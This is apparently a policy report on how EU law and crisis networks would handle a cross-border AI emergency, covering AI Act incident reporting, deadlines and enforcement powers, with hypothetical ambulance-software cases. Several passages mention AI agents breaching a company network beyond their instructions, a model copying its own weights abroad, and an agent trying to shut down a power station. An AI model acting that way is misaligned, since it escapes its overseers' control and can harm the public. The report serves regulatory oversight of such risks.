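# How the European Union would coordinate its response to a cross-border AI emergency

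## Who acts when AI causes harm in several EU countries

The European Union has no single plan for an AI emergency and would rely on two separate sets of arrangements. Under the AI Act, the Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, companies must report serious incidents to regulators, who can order them to correct a product or take it off the market. The 27 Member States and the Union's institutions also run joint crisis networks and procedures, designed mainly for cyberattacks and disasters. A cross-border AI failure could involve both sets of arrangements, and those who have to deal with it will often not be the first to hear of it.

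Suppose that hospitals in Belgium, Spain and Poland use the same AI system to rank emergency patients by urgency, and a faulty update starts putting patients with heart attacks at the back of the queue. The AI Act calls the company that develops the system and puts it on the market the provider, and the hospitals that use it deployers. Hospital staff would notice the problem first, and then the provider. The Act lists ranking emergency patients as a high-risk use. *Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider of a high-risk system to report an incident to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the rules on AI systems, in each country where it occurred. Three national authorities would therefore receive a report, and each would have to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, immediately.

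Many hospital systems, however, are also medical devices in law, and for those Article 73 limits AI Act reports to breaches of fundamental rights. Reports of injuries and deaths go to the national authorities for medical devices under separate rules. The AI Act's reporting duty also does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. The *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, give the start of the reporting duty as 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. If the update went wrong in December 2026, health authorities would probably learn of it from the hospitals well before any AI regulator did.

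AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through many steps on their own, have already broken into a computer network. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed a breach that an agent had carried out from start to finish. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), OpenAI revealed five days later that agents built on two of its models were behind the breach. The agents had acted in unanticipated ways during an internal test.

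A European company that finds intruders in its network would normally turn to its national computer security incident response team, or CSIRT. The CSIRT may not know that the intruder is an AI model, or whose model it is. The AI Act places extra safety duties on providers of the most capable models, which it calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. These providers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models, and "as appropriate" to national authorities, according to the article quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. OpenAI informed the AI Office in July, according to Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026). Somebody would have to connect what the CSIRT knows about the damage with what the AI Office knows about the model.

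### What governments keep and what the Union can do

The treaties leave emergency response with national governments. Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security remains the sole responsibility of each Member State. In civil protection, the Union may only support and coordinate Member States' work. The *Council Recommendation on an EU blueprint for cyber crisis management* (2025), usually called the Cyber Blueprint, applies the same principle to cyber crises. Member States have primary responsibility for response and remediation, and Union bodies cooperate with them. The Council of the European Union, where the Member States' ministers meet, adopted the Blueprint as a recommendation, so it is not binding. The two networks at its centre, however, have a binding legal basis in the Union's 2022 cybersecurity directive, known as NIS2.

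The Union has much more power over products than over emergency services such as ambulances, which the Commission cannot dispatch. The AI Act and the Digital Omnibus rest on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows common rules for the single market, the area in which goods and services move freely between Member States. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that providers based outside the Union must follow them too, which matters because American and Chinese companies make most of the leading models. National authorities can have an unsafe AI system withdrawn or recalled. The AI Office has the same power over some systems, so the Commission may be able to take a faulty system off the market itself.

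Member states' responsibility for national security also limits what regulators are told. The AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If an intelligence service's system failed and caused damage in a neighbouring country, the Act would not require anyone to report it, and the neighbour would depend largely on what the intelligence service's government chose to share.

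### The technical, operational and political levels

Crisis managers in the EU work at three levels. At the technical level, national CSIRTs work together in the CSIRTs network to find out what caused an incident and how to stop it, by exchanging information and examining the traces it left. At the operational level, national cyber crisis authorities work together in EU-CyCLONe, the European cyber crisis liaison organisation network. They assess the consequences for services and the public, propose ways to limit them and keep the political level informed. At the political level, governments decide in the Council what to do jointly, and can use the Integrated Political Crisis Response (IPCR) arrangements for major crises of any kind.

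In the hospital case, technical staff would investigate why the update misranks patients. Operational staff would want to know how many hospitals run that version and where ambulances could go instead. Ministers might have to decide whether to tell every hospital in several countries to switch off the system on the same day.

The cyber networks may not take the case, though. The Council of the European Union defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. The definition does not require an attacker, so an AI service that crashes everywhere would count. A system that stays online but gives wrong answers fits the definition much less well.

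Each of the two networks decides independently whether to activate, so the levels do not form a chain of command. An incident moves to a higher level when its effects spread. *From Cyber Security Incident Management to Cyber Security Crisis Management* (Ruohonen, Rindell and Busetti, 2025) traces this escalation from a single organisation to the sector, the country and then the Union, using the 2023 attacks on Danish energy companies as an example. Attackers compromised more than twenty companies through a firewall flaw for which an update already existed. The energy industry's CSIRT investigated, and the national cybersecurity authority raised the sector's threat level to "very high". The attacks still did not count as a crisis under EU law, which requires an incident to exceed one Member State's capacity or significantly affect at least two Member States.

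Ruohonen and his co-authors knew of no truly pan-European cyber crisis, and they concluded that it remained unclear how crisis management would work at EU level. They had only the Commission's proposal for the Cyber Blueprint to work from. The Council has since set out who does what, which addresses part of their criticism, but only a real crisis or a demanding exercise could show how crisis management would work in practice.

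### Why systems and models have different supervisors

An AI model is the trained core that turns an input into an output. An AI system is the product people use, which includes a model and everything needed to run it. One general-purpose model can be used in a chatbot, a hospital's triage tool and a bank's customer service at the same time. The examples of high-risk systems on the European Commission's *AI Act* page range from robot-assisted surgery to software that sorts job applications.

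*AI View* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Simmons & Simmons, reports that since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has had the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models, and national market surveillance authorities have had the power to enforce those on AI systems. This division is practical because a system causes harm in a particular place and sector, where a national authority can, for example, visit the hospital and talk to the health regulator. A model is the same in every country, so 27 authorities examining it separately would repeat difficult work that few people are qualified to do. The legislators therefore gave the Commission exclusive competence over models.

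Since July 2026, the AI Office has also had exclusive supervision of AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, developed the underlying general-purpose model. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union left some of these systems to national authorities, including those used in critical infrastructure and in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The AI Office also supervises AI systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines.

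When the AI Office supervises a high-risk system, the provider reports serious incidents to the AI Office. The Office then passes the relevant information to the authority of the country where the provider or its legal representative is based, even if nobody was harmed there. If the triage software were not a medical device and came from the company that made its underlying model, the AI Office would receive the first report, and the authorities in Belgium, Spain and Poland might not receive one directly.

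The AI Office has begun to use its powers. It sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### Correcting products and limiting harm

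Questioning companies about past incidents is product supervision, which aims to find unsafe products, have their providers correct them, and check whether those providers met their duties. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists several aims for incident reporting on high-risk systems, including warning authorities early of harmful patterns and holding providers accountable. Crisis management has the narrower and more urgent purpose of limiting harm while it is still spreading, so crisis managers need to know, for example, how many patients are currently at risk.

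Supervisors allow themselves more time than crisis managers do. When a national authority suspects an infringement by a company under the AI Office's supervision, the AI Office has up to four months to answer whether it will act. When a Member State asks for help from the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of incident-response services, the help should arrive within 24 hours. Supervisors can act sooner than their deadline, though, and the consultation notice in the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) lists quick action as one aim of reporting. Crisis managers work with whatever they know at the time, but before the AI Office finds that a company broke the rules, it must present its preliminary findings and respect the company's rights of defence, and its decision has to stand up in the Court of Justice.

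Supervisors and crisis managers still need each other's knowledge. A supervisor may know which products contain a faulty model, information a crisis manager would want in the first hours. Crisis managers may see a pattern of failures across countries before the provider has finished its report.

The table sets out the bodies on both sides.

| Body | Level | Legal basis | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|
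| Market surveillance authorities | National supervision, outside the three crisis levels | AI Act; Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 | Enforce the rules on AI systems and receive serious-incident reports |
| AI Office (part of the Commission) | Union supervision, outside the three crisis levels | AI Act, as amended in 2026 | Supervises general-purpose AI models and some AI systems |
| CSIRTs network | Technical | NIS2 Directive | Shares information about incidents and helps find causes and remedies |
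| EU-CyCLONe | Operational | NIS2 Directive | Assesses the impact of large cyber incidents and links the technical and political levels |
| ENISA, the EU Agency for Cybersecurity | Technical and operational | Regulation (EU) 2019/881 | Provides the secretariat of both cyber networks and combines national reports |
| European Commission, with its Emergency Response Coordination Centre (ERCC) | Operational and political | Article 17 of the Treaty on European Union; Decision No 1313/2013/EU | Connects the Union's crisis mechanisms; through the ERCC, runs the Union Civil Protection Mechanism, by which countries request and offer emergency help |
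| High Representative, with the EU's diplomatic service | Political | Council Decision 2010/427/EU | Leads on external threats and prepares joint situation reports with the Commission |
| Council of the European Union and its Presidency | Political | Article 16 of the Treaty on European Union; Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/1993 | Coordinates the political response through the IPCR |

The Cyber Blueprint lists the Commission among its actors, but not the AI Office or the market surveillance authorities. Its annex lists crisis mechanisms by sector. It gives about a dozen for health and none for digital infrastructure, and it does not include AI as a sector.

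### What counts as an AI emergency

EU law does not define an AI emergency, and the European Parliament and Council of the European Union did not add a term for one when they amended the AI Act's definitions in 2026. The Act does define a serious incident. In the wording quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), this is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Serious harm to one patient in one country would meet this definition. Under the Cyber Blueprint, by contrast, a large-scale cybersecurity incident is one that exceeds a Member State's capacity to respond or significantly affects at least two Member States. It becomes a cyber crisis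 when it stops the internal market from working properly or seriously threatens public safety in several Member States.

In this report, an AI emergency is an event in which an AI system or model causes or threatens serious harm in at least two Member States, and authorities have to act together before they can be sure of the cause. The definition takes the kinds of harm from the AI Act and the two-country test from the Cyber Blueprint. It covers technical faults, deliberate misuse and agents that go beyond their instructions. Unlike the AI Act, it does not require damage to critical infrastructure to be irreversible, because nobody can know in the first hours whether it is.

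A recruitment tool that disadvantages women in ten countries would not count as a cross-border AI emergency. It may well be a serious incident, but regulators have time to deal with it by ordinary means. The Hugging Face breach is a doubtful case because the agents compromised part of one company's infrastructure, which may not have threatened serious harm in two Member States.

No official can declare an AI emergency, because the term has no legal force. Authorities would have to classify the event under an existing category, such as a serious incident, a large-scale cybersecurity incident or a disaster, and that choice would largely determine whom they call first.

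## How incidents with high-risk AI systems reach national authorities

Of these categories, only "serious incident" comes from AI law. When the provider of a high-risk system reports a serious incident under Article 73 of the AI Act, national authorities have a week to take measures. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models instead report serious incidents to the AI Office under Article 55.

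The Act lists both software that ranks emergency calls and software that ranks patients. An ambulance service illustrates the procedure better than a hospital because call-ranking software will often fall outside the law on medical devices, in which case the full reporting duty would cover it. Suppose that ambulance control rooms in Belgium, Spain and Poland use the same system, and that after an update it starts classifying calls about strokes as routine.

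### The four harms

A serious incident occurs when something goes wrong with an AI system and this leads to one of the four harms in Article 3(49). Under the Commission's draft guidance of September 2025, many kinds of problem can meet the first condition. According to the law firm Hunton, the guidance's examples include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour. A system that marks a call about a stroke as routine, for example, has misclassified it.

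The fault can lead to the harm indirectly. A dispatcher accepts the software's ranking, the ambulance leaves late and the patient dies. The European Commission's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting*, a questionnaire that accompanied the draft, defines an incident as causal if the harm in its concrete form would not have occurred without it, and secondary effects count. Nobody may ever know whether the delay killed a particular stroke patient, because some patients die even when help comes quickly, but a few hundred calls might show a pattern. Under Article 73, the provider must report even without proof if a link is reasonably likely.

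Death and serious harm to health are the easiest harms to recognise. Disruption of critical infrastructure is harder, because it must be both serious and irreversible. If an AI system that balances a regional power grid caused an eight-hour blackout, few would doubt that the disruption was serious, but it might not be irreversible, since the power came back. The draft guidance tests seriousness and irreversibility separately, with examples for the first and a list of factors for the second, so a long blackout that leaves the grid intact may well not count as irreversible. The provider would still have to report the blackout if it killed someone or seriously damaged property, but would have 10 or 15 days instead of two.

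The third harm is a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, such as the ban on discrimination. Article 3(49) sets no minimum scale for such a breach, but the European Commission asked respondents for examples of breaches that do and do not significantly interfere with rights on a large scale, which suggests that it wants only the larger ones reported. If so, a biased system's rejection of one job applicant would not be a serious incident, but its rejection of thousands probably would be. For harm to property or the environment, the Act itself requires the harm to be "serious", and the draft offers parameters and examples for judging whether it is.

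### From the control room to the provider

Dispatchers would probably notice the problem with the stroke calls before the provider did. Under Article 26(5), a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. Under the draft guidance, "immediately" means within 24 hours. A deployer that cannot reach the provider takes over the provider's reporting duties. This could be difficult for a small ambulance service that knows little about how the software works.

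Article 26(5) also deals with danger that has not yet caused harm. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authority, and stop using the system. The duty to stop is probably the fastest protection in the Act, because it does not depend on an order. The control rooms would go back to ranking calls by hand, which may be difficult for a service that has dismissed its experienced call-takers. Police forces do not have to include sensitive operational data in their reports.

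### Deadlines for the provider

In the ambulance case, the provider would report to three market surveillance authorities if harm occurred in each country. Article 73 has no special rule for a fault on a server in one country that hurts people in another. The sensible reading is that the incident occurs where people are hurt, since the authorities there have to protect them.

The deadlines in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu depend on the harm:

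| What happened | When the provider must report | Latest date after it becomes aware |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Immediately | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | Immediately | 2 days |
| Death | As soon as it establishes or suspects a causal link | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | As soon as it establishes a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one | 15 days |

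Article 73 requires a provider to report a serious incident "in any event" within 15 days of becoming aware of it, whether or not the provider has finished working out the cause. Lawyers could still argue about when a provider becomes aware. An event is a serious incident only if the AI system led to the harm, so a company might maintain that it knew of no serious incident until it had confirmed the link. The words "in any event" count against this reading, which would leave the final deadlines with very little effect. The 15 days can also start, "where applicable", when the deployer becomes aware, so a provider whose customers are slow to report incidents could lose part of its time without knowing it.

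A widespread infringement is the only trigger in Article 73 that depends on the number of countries. It is an act or omission that breaches EU law protecting individuals and harms their collective interests. Either the same operator must commit it at the same time in at least three Member States, or it must harm people in at least two Member States besides the one where the breach took place or the company is based. The ambulance case involves one provider and three countries, but an honest mistake in an update does not necessarily break the law. If it does, for example because the provider skipped tests that the Act requires, the deadline falls from 10 days to two. The provider would have to judge whether it had broken the law before it knew how quickly it had to report.

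The Act makes these deadlines easier to meet by letting providers submit an incomplete report first and a full one later. A provider unsure about the two-day limit can therefore send what it has. The Commission's draft template has sections for administrative details, the system, the incident, the provider's analysis and further comments. The first three would be most useful in an emergency, and a provider could fill in much of them on the first day.

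### The investigation and the authority's seven days

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, but it does not have to wait for their permission. In the ambulance case, the obvious remedy is to restore the previous version, which could also destroy evidence of the fault. A provider that sends the authorities a short message and keeps a copy of the faulty version could restore the old one within minutes.

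The market surveillance authority has seven days from the provider's report to take appropriate measures under Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the Union's general law on checking products. If the report concerns fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the national bodies that protect those rights, such as equality bodies. Since July 2026, these bodies request any documents they need through the authority, which can obtain them from the provider or deployer.

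The authority must notify the Commission of every serious incident immediately, even if it has taken no action. Under Article 73, it follows the procedure in Article 20 of the product regulation, which uses the Union's rapid alert system for dangerous products, now called Safety Gate. The Commission passes these alerts on to the other Member States, so a country where the call-ranking software has not yet failed could learn of the danger this way. But Safety Gate mostly carries warnings about goods such as toys and chargers, and the officials who read them may not know which control rooms in their country use a particular piece of software.

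If everyone used all the time allowed after a death, the control room would inform the provider after one day, the provider would report 10 days later and the authority would act seven days after that, for a total of 18 days. A responsible provider would report much sooner, since the Act requires it to report as soon as it suspects a link between the system and the death, but an authority would find it hard to prove when the suspicion began. Each Member State sets its own penalties for breaches of the Act, so those for late reporting may differ between Belgium, Spain and Poland.

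### When another law already requires a report

Some companies must already report the same event under another EU law. If a provider's system is for a use listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as emergency calls or power grids, and the provider is subject to equivalent reporting rules, Article 73(9) limits its AI Act reports to breaches of fundamental rights. The draft guidance gives examples under two such laws, the directive on the resilience of critical entities and the regulation on digital resilience in finance (DORA). The European Commission had not settled how Article 73 fits with the data protection regulation and the two main cybersecurity laws, and asked companies for examples.

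This exception could keep many of the most urgent reports from reaching the AI authorities, because companies that run critical infrastructure tend to have other reporting duties. The effect depends on who the provider is. A grid operator that builds its own AI system is the provider, and could report a blackout under the other law alone. If the operator buys the system from a software company that has no equivalent duty, the software company must still report under Article 73. So the same failure could reach an AI authority in one country and only an energy or crisis authority in another.

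Article 73 does not cover AI in several groups of products, including cars, trains and aircraft. The Act leaves most requirements for this AI to the laws on those products. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union added machinery to this group in 2026. The Commission must add rules reflecting Article 73 to the machinery law, and these are to apply by 2 August 2028.

### Whether the duty applies now

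Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, which entered into force six days earlier, postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu still gives 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date.

The postponed sections, however, include Article 6, which determines which AI systems are high-risk. Until Article 6 applies, no system has that status in law, so no provider has anything to report under Article 73. This is true even for uses that Annex III already names, such as call-ranking software, because a use on that list becomes high-risk only through Article 6.

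The legislators therefore postponed Article 73 in effect, though not in law. The duty begins on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of regulated products. The deployers' duties in Article 26, which is in Section 3, begin on the same dates. In December 2026, the AI Act would not require the ambulance services to tell the provider about the stroke calls, or the provider to tell an authority. They could do so voluntarily, and other laws or their contracts might require it.

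Many systems will remain exempt even after those dates. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system that was already on the market only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers the type and model of a system, so a provider that lawfully sells one copy in November 2027 can keep selling the same design for years without the new duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, which should cover systems used by many ambulance services. For other systems, much will depend on whether an update counts as a significant change in design, and a small update could cause severe harm without ending the exemption.

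The guidance is also unfinished. The Act required the European Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission did not publish a draft until 26 September 2025 and took comments on it until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 the Commission's website still had only the draft, and no final version appears to have followed. The Commission can therefore still change the proposed 24-hour limit for deployers and test for causation, and the postponement has given it more time to do so.

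### What authorities can order

National authorities can act without a report from a provider. Under Article 79 of the Act, an authority that has sufficient reason to think an AI system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. News coverage or a call from the health ministry could be reason enough. If the system does not comply, the authority must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it by a set deadline of at most 15 working days, or less under some product laws.

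A withdrawal stops further sales and deliveries, while a recall covers systems that customers already have and, for software, can mean switching them off. In the ambulance case, a withdrawal would protect nobody in the three countries because their control rooms already run the faulty version, so the authorities would need a recall or a correction.

If the company does not act in time, the authority must restrict or prohibit the system on its national market, or have it withdrawn or recalled. These measures are provisional at first. Under Article 82, the authority can also require the company to remove the risk from a high-risk system that meets every requirement of the Act but is still dangerous.

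Companies have a right to be heard before an authority issues an order, and the product regulation gives them at least 10 working days. This is longer than the seven days the authority has to act after receiving an incident report. If protecting health or safety is too urgent to wait, the regulation allows the authority to issue the order first and hear the company afterwards. An authority that wants to issue an order within the week will normally have to rely on this exception. It should be able to show urgency easily when ambulances are arriving late for stroke patients, but this would be much harder in a case of suspected hiring discrimination.

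An incident may also reveal that a provider has classified its system wrongly. The Act lets a provider conclude that its system poses no significant risk even if Annex III lists its use. The provider must document that assessment, and authorities can ask to see it. Under Article 80, an authority that disagrees must require the provider to meet the high-risk rules, and can restrict the system if the provider refuses.

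Article 79 has not been postponed and covers AI systems in general, but for now an authority can assess a system only against the parts of the Act that already apply, such as the bans on certain practices. It could not order the provider of the ambulance software to meet the Act's accuracy requirements before December 2027. Until then, it would have to find a breach of another rule or leave the matter to authorities that enforce other laws.

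### How a national measure spreads

An authority that finds that a problem extends beyond its own country must inform the Commission and the other Member States without undue delay. The company must correct every affected system it has made available in the Union, including in countries whose authorities have not yet noticed the problem. If it cooperates, an order from Belgium could lead it to repair the software in Spain and Poland as well.

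If the company resists, the measure takes longer to reach other countries. For example, if the Belgian authority prohibits the system and notifies the Commission and the other countries on 1 March 2028, they have three months, until 1 June, to object. If nobody does, the Belgian measure counts as justified and authorities in the other countries must take appropriate measures without undue delay. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union left this procedure unchanged in 2026.

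If another authority objects, or the Commission considers the measure contrary to EU law, the Union safeguard procedure under Article 81 begins. The Commission consults the Belgian authority and the company, evaluates the measure and decides within six months of the notification, here by 1 September. If it approves the measure, all Member States must restrict the system; otherwise, Belgium must withdraw the measure. For practices the Act prohibits, such as social scoring, objections are due within 30 days and the decision within 60.

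Six months is too long for an emergency, but the first country to act does not have to wait. The Belgian prohibition takes effect while the other countries consider it, and Spain and Poland can evaluate the system and act for themselves as soon as they hear from Belgium. The procedure is designed to prevent a country from closing its market to a product without good reason, but it could leave the same software illegal in Belgium and still ranking calls in Poland for a time.

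The Commission can avoid this problem by acting itself on the systems that the AI Office supervises, which include many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Before the AI Office restricts, withdraws or recalls such a system, it must notify the market surveillance authority of each national market concerned.

### Whether the national authorities are ready

This process depends on each country having an authority able to do the work. The Act required Member States to designate theirs by 2 August 2025. Nearly a year later, the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union cited delays in setting up national authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. They did not say how many countries were late. They also gave each country an extra year, until 2 August 2027, to have a working regulatory sandbox, a supervised environment for testing new AI systems.

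Designation shows little about how well an authority would cope with the ambulance software. A government can quickly designate an existing regulator, but finding people who can examine an AI system takes much longer. An authority without such people could still forward the provider's report to the Commission, but it would struggle to judge within seven days whether the provider's explanation was true. It would probably depend on the provider or on a better-equipped authority in another country.

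## How incidents with the most capable AI models reach the AI Office

General-purpose models are even harder to examine than the products that use them, and the AI Act leaves them to the AI Office. Suppose the company behind the ambulance software pays an American company for access to a general-purpose model, and the trouble with the stroke calls began when the American company updated the model. The software company has no duty to report under Article 73 before December 2027, but the American company must already report to the AI Office if its model has systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an annotated copy of the law, defines a systemic risk as one that comes from a model's "high-impact capabilities" and can spread through the many products that other companies build on it.

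### What Article 55 requires

Since 2 August 2025, Article 55(1)(c) has required providers of these models to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The Act sets no deadline in days, and the European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover reports under Article 55. A provider that knew its model was delaying ambulances could hardly defend waiting two weeks to report it, but one that had received a single vague complaint might reasonably spend a few days checking it.

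The definition of a serious incident fits models badly, since it covers incidents and malfunctions of AI systems. It clearly covers the late ambulances, because the call-ranking software is an AI system and patients have died. But if a model copied itself from its provider's servers to a computer abroad and had not yet hurt anyone, authorities would want to know at once, even if none of the four harms in the definition had occurred.

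The provider must also tell national authorities "as appropriate", but the Act does not define the phrase. The most sensible reading is that the provider should tell a national authority about an incident when that authority would itself have to act, as those in Belgium, Spain and Poland would in the ambulance case. But the American company may not know which countries its customer sells the software in. The duty also covers only the bodies that apply the AI Act, so a provider could meet it without telling a health ministry or a CSIRT.

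Article 55 does not require the AI Office to pass reports about models on to any national authority, although it must pass on reports about the high-risk systems it supervises. The AI Office could still choose to warn the three countries, within the Act's confidentiality rules.

### The deadlines in the Code of Practice

The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), which providers may sign to show how they meet the Act's duties for models, turns "without undue delay" into days. The deadline for the first report depends on the harm to which the model directly or indirectly led:

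| Harm | Latest date for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the copying of a model's weights out of the company | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

Article 73 has no equivalent of the Code's five-day deadline. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model without the provider's safeguards. The Code covers both theft of the weights and a model copying out its own, so signatories would have to report the model that moved itself abroad. Five days is still a long time in a cyberattack, because an intruder may need only hours to get from one network to the next.

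The period starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, which could happen late. In the ambulance case, dispatchers would complain to the software company, whose engineers would probably look for a mistake in their own code before they suspected the model. The American company can see the requests its model receives, but not what happens to the patients. To shorten this delay, the Code has signatories follow police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and make it easy for customers and users to report problems. A reasonable suspicion that the model led to the harm is enough to require a report.

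The Code allows signatories to miss the deadlines "in exceptional circumstances" but does not define that phrase. A provider could argue that a failure in several countries at once is exceptional, although that is when authorities most need its report.

The first report covers the dates of the incident, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the provider's response, and anything the provider recommends that authorities do. The provider can leave the root cause analysis and any patterns found in its monitoring for later, and it can mark other items as unknown. This order suits an emergency, since a recommendation to switch to manual call-ranking is more useful on the first day than an explanation of the fault. But the Code's minimum list does not include the countries affected or the other products that use the model, and crisis managers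 would want both.

After the first report on an incident, the AI Office may wait weeks for the next. If a provider learned on 1 March that its model had contributed to a death, its first report would be due by 11 March. If it reported that day, an update would be due by 8 April, because the Code requires one every four weeks until the incident is resolved. If the provider resolved the incident on 20 April, its final report would be due by 19 June. Signatories may add similar incidents to the report on the first one, so a provider need not file a separate report on a similar death in Poland a week after one in Belgium. If the AI Office wanted news between these dates, it would have to ask the provider.

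Near misses take even longer to reach the AI Office. If an AI agent tries to shut down a power station and fails, the provider does not have to file an incident report, but it may have to update its Model Report, the safety document that signatories give the AI Office when they release a model. The Code allows a "reasonable amount of time" for the update, and then five business days to send it.

### What binds a provider that has not signed

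Article 55 binds every provider of a model with systemic risk, whether or not it has signed the Code. A provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. For example, it could set its own reporting deadlines and explain why they are short enough. The AI Office would probably compare these with the Code's deadlines, and a provider that allowed itself 30 days to report a death would have a weak case.

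The deadlines are not law, even for signatories. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* states that the Code creates no legally binding obligations. The law firm act legal also calls the Code voluntary but, less accurately, describes its incident commitments as binding obligations. The 2026 amendments support Paul, Weiss' reading. According to a recital in the text on EUR-Lex, the Union's online law library, such codes have limited legal effect and do not create a presumption that a signatory complies with the Act. A signatory that reported a death on the eleventh day would therefore have broken its commitment but not necessarily the law. The Commission would have to show that the delay was "undue" before it could fine the company.

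### The reporting template

The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). Its fields follow the Code's list of information. Providers that have not signed the Code can also use the template, because it is meant to help show compliance with Article 55 itself.

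act legal points out that the template has no field to show whether a report is the first, an update or the final one. That is a small defect when one company reports one incident. It could cause real confusion if several companies were sending reports about the same failure and officials had to work out which version was current.

The Commission also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This should make companies less reluctant to report early, but act legal doubts whether the principle will hold in practice. The AI Office, which would receive the report, is part of the Commission, and the Commission could later fine the company over the same events. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise sending as little as possible until the company understands what happened.

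### Other ways the AI Office may learn of danger

The AI Office can learn of a risk from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts that advises it, without waiting for the provider. Under *Article 90* of the AI Act, the panel can send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The second ground could apply when a provider has not acknowledged how capable its model is. The alert must give the facts, the panel's reasons and a contact point at the provider. The Commission may then use its powers after informing the AI Board, which is made up of Member State representatives, but the alert does not oblige it to. The panel will probably be better at spotting a dangerous capability months ahead than at noticing an incident under way, such as one that delays ambulances in three countries.

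National authorities could notice the ambulances. Once Article 73 takes effect, their notifications could show officials in Brussels that failures in different products involved the same model, if the reports named the model. National authorities can also ask the AI Office to act against a system it supervises, through a single point of contact in each country. As of March 2026, only eight Member States had told the Commission who their contact was, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

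Gao also describes three channels that the Commission has opened:

- Anyone can complain about a suspected infringement that falls under the AI Office's exclusive supervision.
- Companies that build products on a general-purpose model can complain that its provider has breached the Act's duties for models.
- People who work with AI providers can report wrongdoing confidentially through a whistleblower tool.

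The ambulance software company could use the second channel, but its complaint would have to allege a breach of the Act, which is difficult for a customer that knows only that the model has got worse. Whistleblowers may well be the fastest source, because engineers can know that something is wrong long before their company agrees on the wording of a report. Under the Code, one sign of a healthy risk culture is that a signatory does not retaliate against people who give authorities information about systemic risks that they have reasonable grounds to believe is true.

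The press can be quicker than all of these. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur for the AI Act, complained that the Union had learned of the OpenAI agents' breach of Hugging Face from a company blog post.

### How fast the AI Office could act

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on models since 2 August 2026, mostly through the AI Office. The Act rarely sets time limits for the Commission, so the times in this table are estimates based on the steps each power requires.

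| Power | Main steps beforehand | Soonest realistic effect |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | A written request with a purpose and a deadline | Request within hours, answers within days |
| Evaluation of a model (Article 92) | Consulting the AI Board; a decision on access; possibly appointing experts | Start within days, findings after weeks or months |
| Mitigation measures (Article 93) | An evaluation that raises serious and substantiated concern | Weeks or months |
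| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | Normally hearing the provider | Days if urgent, otherwise weeks |
| Interim measures (Implementing Regulation 2026/1755) | Evidence of urgency and of an apparent infringement | Days |
| Fines (Article 101) | Preliminary findings and at least 21 days for the provider to reply | Months |

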